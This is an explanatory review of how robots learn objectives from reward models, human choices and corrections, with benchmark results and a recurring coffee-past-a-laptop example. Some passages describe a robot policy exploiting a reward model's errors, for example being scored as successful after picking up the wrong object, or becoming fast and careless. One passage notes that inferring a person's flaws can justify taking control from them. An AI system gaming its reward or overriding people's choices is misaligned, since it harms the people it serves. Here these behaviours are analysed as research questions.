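Lee and colleagues built a benchmark of 2,831 videos from 14 kinds of robot, with every label checked by people against its video, and tested 22 models on it. Their own eight-billion-parameter model had the smallest average error, 0.67 points on the five-point scale, just ahead of GPT-5 mini at 0.69. GPT-5 had an error of 0.81, Gemini 3 Pro 0.85 and the weakest model 1.61. If all five scores were equally common, answering 3 every time would give an error of 1.2, so the best models cut that by a little under half.

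Each model's error varied widely between robots and scenes, so someone choosing a model for a robot in their own kitchen would learn little from its average score. Gemini 3 Pro's error was 0.37 on one set of recordings and 1.49 on another, and GPT-5's ranged from 0.28 to 1.37. Even the RoboReward model that came first overall had an error of 1.39 on one two-armed robot.

Liang and colleagues tested how well models could order failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task, using recordings from robots and scenes that the models hadn't seen. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect ordering and about 0 for a random one. Robometer scored 0.64, and the two RoboReward models scored 0.50 and 0.47. Robometer scored only 0.31 when trained on progress labels alone. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64.

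Wu and colleagues' progress model looks weak at matching time-based labels but good at ordering pairs. Its estimates were within 0.2 of the label 51% of the time, and its average error was 0.30. Always answering 0.5 would be within 0.2 of the label 45% of the time and have a smaller average error, 0.27, if the test frames were spread evenly over time, as the training frames were. But in 80 simulated runs, the model put between 80% and 93% of pairs in the right order, judged by the simulator's signals. Some of the error on the first test probably comes from the labels, which are accurate only if the robot progresses at a constant rate.

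So a model can misjudge how much progress a robot has made and still provide a useful reward. A model can also do well on one test and badly on another. GPT-5 mini came second in Lee and colleagues' benchmark, but Liang and colleagues found that it was poor at detecting failures from changes in its scores during a run. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed failures and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.33. The smaller RoboReward model scored 0.74, despite making larger errors than GPT-5 mini on the benchmark, and Robometer scored 0.81.

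### Do robots learn from them?

A robot trained with one of these models practises a task, receives a score for each attempt or each moment, and adjusts its policy to raise that score. These are the main results on real robots:

| Test | Success before | Success after | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues: put a toy monkey on a towel | 5% | 50% with RoboReward 8B | 75% with human scores, 10% with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 |
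| Lee and colleagues: open a drawer | 10% | 80% with RoboReward 8B | 90% with human scores, 45% with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 |
| Liang and colleagues: a one-stage task | 20% | 85% with Robometer | 55% with RoboReward 4B |
| Liang and colleagues: a two-stage task | 20% | 70% with Robometer | 20% with RoboReward 4B |
| Zhang and colleagues: average of five tasks | 12% | 68% with ReWiND | 10% with an earlier reward model |

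The gains are large, although Lee and colleagues and Liang and colleagues ran only 20 trials for each result. On the monkey task, for example, the robot succeeded 10 times with RoboReward scores and 15 times with human scores. In the ReWiND experiments, a person still told the robot when it had succeeded and reset the scene after each attempt. The reward model therefore had to guide the robot towards the goal, but did not have to detect whether it had got there.

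Wu and colleagues used progress scores to decide which of a robot's own attempts it should copy. The robot made 60 attempts at each of four tasks. The researchers dropped the lowest-scoring attempts and trained the policy on the others, giving extra weight to those with the highest scores. Success rose on all four tasks, by between 12 and 80 percentage points. But using bad scores can be worse than using none. When the researchers scored the same attempts using Qwen3-VL without the extra training, success rose on two tasks and fell on the other two, including a drop from 47% to 18% at opening a drawer.

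Their results in simulation are less convincing. Reinforcement learning with the progress model raised the success rate from 55.6% to 58.9%, but the rate varied by two or three points between evaluations, and they trained only one policy with each reward.

### Two deliveries of the same coffee

Suppose a robot makes two videos of itself delivering coffee. In one it takes the direct 1.0 m path over the laptop, described in the opening section, and in the other it takes the 1.4 m detour around the laptop. Nothing spills, and both videos end with a full mug in front of the person.

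RoboReward's scale grades the final state, which is the same in both videos, so both should get a 5. The model receives the whole video, but it is trained on labels that don't depend on the route.

Scoring every frame isn't necessarily better. Suppose the robot moves 10 cm per step, each attempt lasts 20 steps, and a perfect progress model gives the fraction of the path completed, which stays at 1 after delivery. On the direct path, the scores add up to 5.5 during the ten steps of the delivery and 10 during the ten steps after it, for a total of 15.5. On the detour, they add up to 7.5 during the 14 steps of the delivery and 6 during the six steps after it, for a total of 13.5.

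| Way of scoring | Over the laptop | Around the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Final state, from 1 to 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Progress, added up over 20 steps | 15.5 | 13.5 |
| This person's reward, with weights of −1 on length and −2 on closeness | −2.6 | −1.6 |

A robot that maximised total progress would carry the mug over the laptop because that route is faster. The progress model would still correctly measure how much of the delivery was complete.

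Robometer can also compare the two videos directly, but it never trains on pairs of complete successes at the same task, so its training doesn't teach it which delivery is better. Its base model may contribute some common sense about laptops. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that Robometer hasn't learned to predict states that matter for safety, and suggest adding a separate output trained on safety labels. Robometer did well at detecting failures in a test that included drops and spills, but detecting a spill after it happens is too late to protect the laptop.

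Adding "keep it away from the laptop" to the instruction might help if the model connects those words to what happens in the middle of the video. Training on labels for final states does little to teach that connection, because the final state looks the same whether the mug crossed the keyboard or went around it.

### When the robot exploits a mistake

Reinforcement learning changes a policy in whatever direction raises its score. If the reward model repeatedly makes the same mistake, the robot can learn to behave in ways that trigger it.

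In the tests by Liang and colleagues, RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the robot picked up the wrong object. That score also ended the attempt, so the robot had no chance to correct its mistake. This helps explain why RoboReward did so much worse than Robometer in the table. However, Liang and colleagues developed Robometer, and they compared it with the smaller RoboReward model. Lee and colleagues used the larger one on their robot.

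Robometer also can't detect contact forces or how firmly the gripper is holding something until the effects are visible on camera. If the camera can't see inside the mug, a mug that has lost half its coffee on the way looks the same as a full one, and a robot trained on Robometer's scores could become fast and careless.

Results from all three methods that train on failures suggest that training on more of them helps, but Liang and colleagues note that many real failures are rare or specific to one task. Having a person confirm each success, as in the ReWiND experiments, prevents some of the worst errors, but that person then has to watch the robot practise.

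### Whose preferences does the model supply?

Even a reward model that made no mistakes about the video would give everyone the same objective. Its inputs are the instruction and the video. If two people ask for coffee in the same words and the robot does the same thing, both deliveries get the same score, even if one person has an expensive laptop open on the table and the other has an old one they were going to throw away.

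A common reply is that the model's judgment should be only a starting point, which the person can then correct. This fits the Bayesian approach from the earlier sections. Suppose the robot considers two possible weights on closeness to the laptop, −2 and −0.5, and a language model gives a 90% probability that this person's weight is −2. The true weight is −0.5, and the person chooses the direct path whenever the robot asks. With β = 1, the robot's belief in the −2 weight falls from 90% to 83% after one answer, then to 71%, 57% and 41%, so it takes four answers for −0.5 to become the more likely weight. With a starting probability of 99%, it would take eight answers, and with 100%, no number of answers would change the robot's belief.

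A first guess from the model can save the person time, but a confident wrong guess wastes it, so how well this works depends on whether the model's probabilities are reliable for people with unusual preferences. A progress score is also harder to correct than a probability, because it doesn't separate the things the person might care about. A designer could add a penalty for passing near the laptop and learn how large it should be from the person's choices, but progress and penalties have no common unit. When Wu and colleagues added their three rewards, the robot did worse than with any one of them alone.

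Liang and colleagues tested whether further training can correct a reward model by fine-tuning Robometer on about 11,000 recordings of robot failures and corrections. This raised its τ on that kind of data from 0.44 to 0.80. The same training brought the original Qwen3-VL model to only 0.10, so Robometer was a much better starting point. But the recordings trained Robometer to recognise success and failure at the tasks, not one person's tastes, and few people would record thousands of examples to teach a robot how they like their coffee.

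The tests of RoboReward, Robometer and Large Reward Models in 2026 measure whether the robot completes a task. They don't show how quickly a person could change a model's standard for how the task should be done. ROSETTA comes closer, because the same person comments on the robot's behaviour several times and then says whether it has improved. Some comments were about how the robot did the task, such as "go slower, that's stressful to watch", and the system could often turn these into a suitable reward.

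As with physical corrections, though, a ROSETTA user would probably have to see the mug pass over the laptop before thinking to mention it. The system trains its policies in simulation and shows the user a video, so the first spill would at least happen in simulation. A later section covers robots that ask about what people leave unsaid.

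## Can objectives be inferred from imperfect choices?

Most of the methods so far infer an objective by assuming that people pick better options more often than worse ones. But people also act out of habit, misjudge risks and struggle with joysticks. Someone who carries coffee over an open laptop may not care about the laptop, or may care a lot but not be paying attention. The robot should behave differently in these two cases.

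### One path, several explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat a person's behaviour as the result of a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy, and it includes all the person's reasoning, biases and bad habits. The robot sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R), and has to work out both R and p.

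Suppose that in the four-path example the person always takes path B, which keeps the mug away from both the laptop and the person. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | How the person plans | Weights on laptop and person | What a robot with this reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Picks the path with the highest reward | (1, 1) | Take B |
| Anti-rational | Picks the path with the lowest reward | (−1, −1) | Take A, over the laptop and past the person |
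| Habit | Takes B whatever the reward is | (0, 0) | Take any path |

Blocking path B with a lamp doesn't help the robot here, although it earlier helped the robot distinguish between people who cared about different things. With B blocked, a rational person with weights (1, 1) and an anti-rational person with weights (−1, −1) both take C or D. The habit can lead to the same choice, because it can include a rule for what to do when a lamp is in the way.

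Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that ignores the reward and always produces that policy. The result holds even if the robot knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so more observation can't identify the person's reward function.

The possible loss is large. Suppose the robot considers only the weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Path B is the best path under (1, 1) but 2 points worse than the best under (−1, −1). Path C is 1 point worse than the best under each. No plan can guarantee a loss of less than 1, which is half the largest possible loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general version of this result, in which every policy risks at least half the worst possible loss.

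### Why the simplest explanation isn't the right one

The anti-rational explanation seems contrived, so it is natural to prefer simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure how simple a planner and reward are by their Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces them.

Any planner and reward that fit the person's behaviour can together reproduce it, so the pair can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The habit explanation is almost exactly as simple as the behaviour, because it consists of a description of what the person does, a reward of zero and a short instruction to ignore the reward.

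Another very simple explanation gives the person a reward of 1 for whatever they actually do and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. According to this explanation, the person never makes a mistake, so even knocking a mug over their keyboard counts as something they wanted to do.

The anti-rational explanation is also simple, because it only adds one minus sign to the reward and another to the planner. Even if the robot somehow found the right planner and reward, their exact opposites would be almost as simple.

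A sensible explanation probably needs more information, because it has to specify which actions were mistakes and how serious they were. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. To know how much someone really values chocolate, a robot would have to know the size of this effect for that person.

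Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. If the robot prefers the simplest reward, it will choose the habit explanation, in which the reward is zero. If it prefers the simplest planner, it will rank the explanation in which the person never makes mistakes very high.

### What the theorem doesn't show

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is complex. They point out that people disagree about what counts as rational, and that nobody has found a simple rule for separating people's wants from their errors. Even if the conjecture is wrong, the sensible explanation would only tie with the habit explanation in simplicity. The results also depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the right explanation is a single character, but they would have to know the right explanation first.

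The theorem also doesn't show that people's wants are unknowable. People constantly judge what others want, and they often agree with each other. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation, about which rewards are plausible and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. They call these normative assumptions.

In the noisily rational choice model, β = −1 with weights (−1, −1) gives every path the same probability as β = 1 with weights (1, 1), so the robot can't determine from any demonstration which pair is correct. The methods in the earlier sections avoid this problem by assuming that β isn't negative, which few people would object to.

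If the person says "I don't want coffee near my laptop", this is strong evidence of what they want, but only if the robot assumes that people usually mean what they say. Speech is also behaviour, and an anti-rational person might say the opposite of what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

Evidence about how a person reaches a decision could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand and calls his bet. She may want his money, or she may be attracted to him and want to flatter him by letting him win. These two rewards are exact opposites here. If she called because her cards led her to expect a win, she wants the money, but if she called because Bob's confidence led her to expect a loss, she wants to flatter him. An observer who could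 see which calculation she made could tell what she wants, but only by correctly identifying what each step in her brain represents.

A robot can also affect the choices it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and concludes from their purchases that they like the products. Separating the planner from the reward helps describe this mistake, because the advertisements may have made people's choices worse without changing what they want. But the same reasoning can justify taking control away from a person if the robot thinks they plan badly. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their framework doesn't yet include a person's right to decide for themselves.

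### How much do smaller errors matter?

Most robots will assume that people are at least trying to get what they want, so the practical worry is that robots will be wrong about the details of how people choose. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out which of these errors are harmless when the robot has unlimited data. Their weaker standard requires the learned reward to have the same best policies as the true reward, and their stronger standard requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

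| What the robot assumes | When it still finds the best policies | When it still ranks all policies correctly |
|---|---|---|
| The person always takes a best action | Only if the assumption is exactly right | Never guaranteed |
| The person is noisily rational in each action | If the person sometimes takes every action, and takes the best ones most often | If only β is wrong |
| The person balances reward against keeping their actions random (maximum causal entropy) | In some cases, with no simple description | If only the weight on randomness is wrong |

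The noisily rational model therefore tolerates many errors when the robot only needs the best policy. Suppose three routes are worth 2, 1 and 0 to a person, who takes them 60%, 10% and 30% of the time because the middle one is hard to notice. With β = 1, the robot infers that the best route is worth 1.8 more than the middle one and 0.7 more than the worst. It correctly picks the best route, but if something blocks that route, the robot picks the worst one instead of the middle one.

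Even the weaker guarantee fails if the person's most common action is a mistake. For example, someone who tilts the mug on most trips because the arm is hard to control would teach the robot to tilt it.

All three models also fail if the robot has the wrong discount rate, which sets how much less later rewards count, or is wrong about the effects of actions. Suppose a person moves the laptop to avoid a spill five steps later, and the effort counts as a loss of 1 point. If they choose perfectly and their discount rate is 0.9, avoiding the spill must be worth at least 1.7 points to them. A robot that assumes a rate of 0.5 would infer at least 32 points. If it later planned with the correct rate, it might accept an immediate loss of almost 19 points to prevent the same spill.

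Skalse and Abate find the sensitivity to discount rates surprising, because researchers often choose these rates somewhat arbitrarily. But they use a strict standard, under which a learned reward fails if its best policies differ at all from those of the true reward, even if the difference would hardly matter to the person. They expect small errors in the discount rate to produce similar policies, but leave analyzing such cases to later work.

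Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, instead study how large the error in the inferred reward can be. They identify conditions, which they consider reasonable, under which this error is at most proportional to the error in the human model. Under those conditions, halving the error in the model halves the largest possible error in the reward, so improving the model is worthwhile even if it remains imperfect. They also check their theory with simulated and human data.

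### When a bias is informative

A robot that knows about a person's bias can allow for it, and may even learn more from that person than from a perfectly rational one. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) show this in *Human irrationality* by changing the equation that defines optimal planning in several ways, each representing a different kind of irrationality.

For example, suppose a detour around the laptop scores −1 for the extra effort, and the robot is trying to infer whether a person scores the risk to the laptop on the direct path at −2 or −4. A rational person takes the detour either way, so the robot learns nothing. But suppose the person is short-sighted and feels only a third of the risk when choosing. A risk of −2 then feels like −0.7, so they take the direct path, while a risk of −4 feels like −1.3, so they take the detour. The robot can therefore infer the score from their choice.

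This works only if the robot's model of the person includes the bias. If it assumes the person is rational and sees them take the direct path, it will infer that they value the risk at no worse than −1 and protect the laptop less than they want.

### Fetching coffee or showing how

People may also behave differently when they know that a robot is learning from them. Suppose a newspaper lies on the table and the person has no preference between moving the mug over it and around it. Someone who is just fetching coffee will go around it half the time. Someone who is teaching the robot might go over it every time, to show that this is allowed. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, call the first person literal and the second pedagogic.

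Suppose the robot starts with a 50% probability that the newspaper is off limits, in which case everyone would go around it. The robot then sees the person go around the newspaper. If it assumes they are just fetching coffee, the probability rises to 67%. If it assumes they are teaching, the probability rises to 100%, because a teacher who didn't mind would have gone over the newspaper. Wrongly assuming that the person is teaching can therefore make the robot certain of something false, while wrongly assuming that they are just fetching coffee only leaves it less sure than it could be.

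Milli and Dragan prove that the same ordering holds in any task where the person and the robot share a payoff. From best to worst (with ties possible), the combinations are:

1. a teacher and a robot that expects teaching
2. a teacher and a literal robot
3. a literal person and a literal robot
4. a literal person and a robot that expects teaching

Whether a person is teaching or acting literally, the robot that expects that behaviour does best, because it responds to it as well as possible. A robot that expects literal behaviour does at least as well if the person teaches instead, because teaching is by definition at least as helpful to it. But a robot that expects teaching does worse with a literal person than a robot that expects literal behaviour would. So if the robot can't tell what the person is doing, the literal assumption is safer.

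They then tested this on data from 60 people who had moved through small grid worlds for a bonus of two cents a point. Reaching the goal earned 10 points, and stepping on a tile of a dangerous colour lost 2. One group earned points only for their own moves. The other group also earned the points a learner scored after seeing their demonstration, which gave them a reason to teach. The robot had to infer which of three colours were dangerous.

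As the proof predicts, a robot that expected teaching from literal people did significantly worse than one that interpreted teachers literally. But with people who had a reason to teach, the literal robot also did slightly better than the robot that expected teaching, although this difference wasn't significant. In simulations where people followed the teaching model exactly, the robot that expected teaching did better, so the model must have been wrong about real teachers.

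One reason is that some people in the teaching group didn't teach in the way the teaching model assumed. The literal model described 30% of the group better. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the accuracy of the robot that used the teaching model fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%. This drop is too small to explain the results with real people, so people must also have differed from the model in other ways.

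As this experiment shows, researchers can test an assumption about how people choose by paying them to pursue a known objective and checking whether the robot infers it. The test still assumes that participants want the money, but that is easier to accept than a detailed theory of how they choose.

A model that predicts people better doesn't always help the robot infer what they want. Milli and Dragan prove this with an example of nine observations, which can be adapted to the coffee table. Suppose three people don't care about the laptop, and two of them carry the mug over it while one passes close by. Six people do care, and two of them pass close by while four take the detour. Model 1 correctly predicts that people who care pass close by a third of the time, while Model 2 predicts two thirds.

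The data are four times as likely under Model 1 as under Model 2. But if the robot starts by assuming that half of people care about the laptop, Model 1 gives a 50% probability that someone who passes close by cares, and Model 2 gives 67%. Model 2's answer is better, since two of the three people who passed close by do care, but only because its error offsets the robot's prior, which is too low. With the correct prior of two thirds, Model 1 would also give 67%. The example shows that a human model shouldn't be judged by its predictions alone, but it isn't a reason to prefer inaccurate models.

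Milli and Dragan suggest putting more effort into robots that are easy to teach, since a simple robot may help people teach well.

### What the person could have shown

A robot can also misjudge which options a person had. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020) study this problem in *I Know What You Meant*, using the example of someone teaching an assistive arm to carry coffee upright with a joystick. The arm is so hard to control that even the person's best attempt spills some of the coffee.

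Suppose the robot considers two hypotheses equally likely. Under one, each quarter of the coffee spilled costs the person 1 point, and under the other it earns them 1 point. The person spills three quarters of the cup, and the only other thing they could have done was spill all of it. With β = 1, the robot's conclusion depends on which options it thinks they had:

| Options the robot considers | Belief that the person wants the cup upright, after one demonstration | After three identical demonstrations |
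|---|---|---|
| Spilling none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all | 12% | 0.2% |
| Spilling three quarters or all (correct) | 73% | 95% |
| Spilling three quarters only | 50% | 50% |

A robot that overestimates a person's abilities can, at worst, become more confident of the wrong objective with every demonstration. If it underestimates them, the worst outcome is that it learns nothing. Jonnavittula and Losey prove this for a perfectly rational person and recommend erring towards underestimation.

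Waiting for the person to demonstrate everything they can do would take the robot too long. With two possible movements and β = 5, the chance of seeing the worse one in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%. Jonnavittula and Losey's robot instead generates alternatives that the person could probably have produced, both by adding small random errors to the demonstration and by working out similar movements that would need less or steadier steering. If these alternatives spill more than the demonstration did, the robot infers that the person was trying to keep the cup upright.

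Ten students tested the method by controlling a real robot arm with seven joints using a simple joystick. In the coffee task, moving the arm across the table also tilted the cup. The method estimated the reward more accurately than either Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning that assumed people could demonstrate anything or a method that added only random errors. It also produced better motions, which participants preferred.

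The researchers deliberately made the tasks too difficult to demonstrate well, so the robot was right to infer that people might be unable to do what they wanted. The method might do worse with a skilled person who tilts a cup on purpose, since the robot could wrongly conclude that the person can't keep it upright.

### Unskilled or unconcerned?

A robot can also estimate a person's skill and preferences together, because preferences make some choices consistently more common, while a lack of skill makes all choices more random. If someone takes paths B and C nine times each and paths A and D once each, they probably care about the laptop and are fairly skilled. If they take each path five times, they look unskilled, and the robot can't tell what they prefer.

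The noisily rational formula contains β and the weights only as a product. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues separate skill from preferences by making each candidate's weights add up to 1, so that the weights express only relative importance. This convention is reasonable, but it makes someone who doesn't care much about any of the features look the same as someone who cares but is unskilled.

In simulations, a robot learned how a person wanted it to travel through areas with different rules. When it assumed the wrong skill level for the person, the learned reward led to about 100 times as much regret (the loss compared with the best behaviour) as when it estimated skill and preferences together. This was a severe test because the assumed level was always far from the true one, such as treating a novice as an expert. Assuming the wrong preferences also made the robot misjudge skill, and more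 demonstrations didn't reduce this error for unskilled people.

In joint estimation, the robot chose from a fixed list of possible people, and regret was about six times higher when the true person wasn't on the list. Searching a continuous range of skills and preferences instead reduced regret by more than half in such cases, but took about four times as long.

Carreno-Medrano and colleagues also applied the method to six real people who had each steered a simulated warehouse robot once. Nobody knew these people's true preferences, so the researchers could check only whether the estimates seemed plausible. The inferred preferences led to shorter routes with fewer turns, and most of these routes also broke fewer of the rules the users had set.

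One user took a fairly short route and never entered a restricted area, but broke the road rules 15 times. The robot found two good explanations. The user might be skilled and not care about the roads, or unskilled and not care about the restricted areas. Averaging the two gave a low estimate of the user's skill and almost no weight on avoiding restricted areas, even though the user had avoided all of them. A safer robot would keep both explanations and ask the user about the restricted areas before driving through one.

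## How does a robot learn which features matter?

Suppose a person only cares that the mug stays upright when a robot arm carries their coffee. The robot has no feature for tilt, only one for whether the arm passes low over the table. It starts with two equally likely hypotheses, that the person gives low paths a reward of 1 or that the person is indifferent to height. This arm is easier to hold level near the table, so eight out of ten demonstrations are low.

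The person has no opinion about height, but with β = 1, ten demonstrations make the robot 86% confident that the person likes the mug low, and thirty make it 99.5% confident. More demonstrations of the same kind would only make the robot more confident, and it would still tilt the mug whenever tilting helped keep the mug low.

Keeping a probability for each hypothesis doesn't solve this, because the probabilities add up to 1 even if every hypothesis is wrong. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) argues that such a robot estimates which hypothesis is correct without checking whether any of them is. In one of the paper's examples, a person pushes the robot's arm to keep a cup upright, but the robot's only feature is distance from the table. The robot keeps changing the weight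 on that distance, and the arm's path starts to oscillate.

### Matching the robot's features to the person's

The quantities that someone extracts from a scene to judge a task are their representation of it. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, define representation alignment as a measure of how well the robot's representation, φ_R, matches the person's, φ_H:

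ψ(φ_R, φ_H) = −min_F Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R − φ_H‖² − λ · dim(φ_R).

The sum runs over the situations the robot might see. F is the matrix that best reconstructs the person's features from the robot's, so the first term is the error that remains. The second term subtracts λ for each feature the robot uses, because irrelevant features can lead the robot to learn from coincidences. F can only take weighted sums of the robot's features, because a more complicated translation would need many more examples from the person.

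For example, suppose a person cares whether the mug is away from the laptop and whether it is upright. Each feature is 1 or 0, and there are four situations, one for each combination. With λ = 0.1, three robots would score as follows:

| Robot's features | Reconstruction error | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 1.5 | −1.6 |
| Laptop and tilt | 0 | −0.2 |
| Laptop, tilt and three irrelevant features | 0 | −0.5 |

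If λ were above 1.5, the robot without a tilt feature would score higher than the one with it, so the designer has to decide how bad an omission is. Also, nobody can look up φ_H directly. The formula is therefore more useful as a statement of the goal than as something a robot can calculate.

### Chosen by hand or learned from raw data

Bobu, Peng and colleagues reviewed over 100 papers and found that every way of representing a task has drawbacks. Hand-chosen features keep learning manageable and let people see what the robot is taking into account, but no designer can list everything that users might care about.

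Raw data, such as camera images, may contain all the relevant information, but the robot has to work out which parts matter. This can take thousands of demonstrations per task. With fewer, the robot may rely on a feature that fits the demonstrations only by coincidence.

A neural network can compress raw data into a shorter list of numbers, called an embedding. The designer often trains it on a substitute task, such as reconstructing the image or predicting what happens next. This requires less work from the user, but the designer has to find a task that makes the network keep the information the user cares about. For example, a network can reconstruct most of a kitchen scene accurately but lose the angle of a mug.

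The few studies that measure alignment suggest that features help a lot only when they are good. In one study, features that people taught one at a time had about a third of the alignment error of raw data, but the errors were similar when the learned features were noisy.

### When no weights explain a correction

In 2018, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues presented a way to detect missing features, which they extended in 2020. The robot estimates β along with the weights. If even the best weights explain the person's behaviour only with a low β, the robot may be missing a feature. The method gives every candidate weight vector the same length, because otherwise shrinking the weights could inflate the estimate of β.

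Suppose the robot has features for the laptop and the person's space. In the last section's example of 20 deliveries, someone who mostly took paths B and C looked fairly skilled (the best fit is β = 2.2, with all the weight on the laptop), and someone who took each path five times looked unskilled (β = 0). But a skilled person who only cares about keeping the mug level could also take each path equally often, if the path that makes this easiest changes from day to day.

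Considering every combination of weights and β takes too long while someone is pushing the arm. For corrections, the robot instead compares the push u with the smallest push u* that would have changed its known features by the same amount:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where k is the number of dimensions in the push, and λ now sets how much the person dislikes effort. Suppose the robot only has a feature for height. A push of 3 units down and 0.5 sideways is almost as efficient as possible, so β̂ is high. With 3 units down and 4 sideways, β̂ is 64 times lower, because the sideways effort achieved nothing that the robot can measure.

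The robot converts β̂ into a probability p that its features can explain the push, using earlier pushes from people whose aims the researchers knew. It then updates the weights as in the section on corrections, but multiplies the step by p, so the weights barely change when p is close to zero. In the cup example, this stopped the robot from learning a false preference about height, and the oscillation disappeared. But the robot still hadn't learned that the person wanted the cup upright. The robot could also stop and ask what the person meant, as Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues suggest for tasks that people and robots do together.

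In a test of the version for demonstrations, 12 people guided a real arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. When they were avoiding the laptop and the robot had a feature for it, the robot found the right weights with a high β. In a simulated demonstration that kept the cup away from the person's body, which the robot had no feature for, its beliefs spread over all the weights and the lowest values of β.

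### When β gives no warning

This check fails in the opening example. If eight out of ten demonstrations are low, the best fit for a robot that can measure only height is β = 1.4. This is higher than the robot's initial assumption of β = 1, so the check does not indicate that a feature is missing.

Bobu and Peng (2022), in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, call this feature confusion. The person is responding to something the robot can't represent, but the robot's existing features explain the person's behaviour well enough. Feature confusion becomes more likely as the robot has more features, because some combination of them will probably fit. More data helps only if it is varied. For example, the robot could ask for a demonstration with a tall box on the table, so that a low path would require tilting the mug. But it would have to suspect that tilt matters in order to choose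 that test.

A robot that has seen only a few pushes often can't tell whether a low β means that the person is clumsy or that a feature is missing. A low β can also mean that someone taught the robot the right feature badly, a problem the next section covers.

### Teaching one feature at a time

When a robot suspects that a feature is missing, it can ask a person about that feature instead of asking for more demonstrations and learning a reward from raw data. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for this called FERL. It uses feature traces, which are short movements from a state where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach closeness to a laptop, the person holds the robot's arm over the laptop and moves it away until they are comfortable with the distance.

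The procedure has five steps:

1. Someone corrects the robot, and the estimated β falls below a threshold.
2. The robot asks for several feature traces.
3. A small neural network learns to give each state a feature value between 0 and 1.
4. The robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero.
5. It returns to the correction it couldn't explain, updates the weight and plans a new path.

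Each trace provides many training examples because the feature's value should fall throughout the movement. For any two states on a trace, the network predicts which has more of the feature, using the two-option choice formula with feature values in place of rewards.

A trace with 21 states gives 210 pairs, so ten such traces give 2,100. Another 90 pairs train the network to give all the starting states about the same value and all the ending states about the same value.

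FERL learned rewards that worked in more situations than those from a method based on demonstrations, with much less human input. Bobu and colleagues tested it on six features, including keeping a cup upright and keeping the arm away from a person. It had trouble when the network received both positions and orientations, because the network picked up coincidental correlations between them. The researchers therefore showed results for networks trained on only one of the two, so a designer had already told the robot whether the feature depended on position or orientation.

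The method assumes that the person knows what they were trying to correct and can demonstrate it. This is easy for a feature like distance from a laptop, but harder for one like slowing down near objects. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) describes a later version in which the person can also teach all the features one by one before demonstrating the whole task.

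### Asking which movements are alike

People can also teach a robot several features at once without naming any of them. In *SIRL* (2023), a person sees three trajectories and picks the two that are most similar. As in CLEA, a neural network then learns features that place those two close together and the third further away.

Suppose two of the three deliveries keep the mug level but take different routes, while the third tilts the mug and takes the same route as one of the others. A person who cares about tilt will probably pair the two level deliveries, while someone who cares more about the route will pair the two that share it. The robot uses many such answers to learn which differences people notice, without having to know φ_H.

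*What Matters to You?* (2023) also uses similarity judgments, defining a person's and a robot's visual representations as aligned if the person and the robot would judge the same videos to be similar.

The robot still needs other evidence for the weights, but it can use the same features for different people and tasks. However, nobody knows what each number in the embedding means, so a person can't easily check whether one of them represents tilt.

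### Marking the relevant parts of the state

Since then, researchers have increasingly used language to find features. ELEMENTAL has a model propose features before the robot infers their weights from demonstrations. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) instead starts with a fixed description of the scene and uses a language model to mark the relevant parts.

In one example, a robot arm delivers a coffee mug in a scene with a table, a laptop and a person. The state consists of 19 numbers: three for the gripper's position, nine for its orientation, three for the person's position, three for the laptop's position, and one for the table's height. Given an instruction and a description of the scene, GPT-4o returns a mask with a 1 for each number that matters and a 0 for each that doesn't. For "Stay away from the laptop", a correct mask has six ones, for the positions of the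 gripper and the laptop.

The robot trains one neural network to give a reward for any state s and instruction ℓ. To the usual maximum-entropy loss, it adds a masking loss:

L_mask = E[ Σ_s Σ_j (1 − mⱼ) · |R(s⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − R(s | ℓ)| ],

where mⱼ is the mask for the j-th number, and s⁽ʲ⁾ is the same state with random noise added to that number only. If changing the person's recorded position lowers the predicted reward from 2.0 to 1.7 when the instruction was only about the laptop, this adds 0.3 to the loss. The network therefore learns to ignore the person's position when it follows that instruction.

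The mask is useful when two features coincide in the demonstrations. If the person always sat beside the laptop, a path that avoids one also avoids the other, so the robot can't tell from the demonstrations alone which one matters. The mask separates the two without new demonstrations.

A simpler method would be to replace the irrelevant numbers with zeros. But if the language model wrongly marks the laptop's position as irrelevant, the network can never recover it. With the masking loss, the network can still learn to use the position if the demonstrations provide enough evidence that it matters. In the experiments, zeroing the numbers worked well with perfect masks but poorly with masks from GPT-4o, especially as the number of demonstrations grew.

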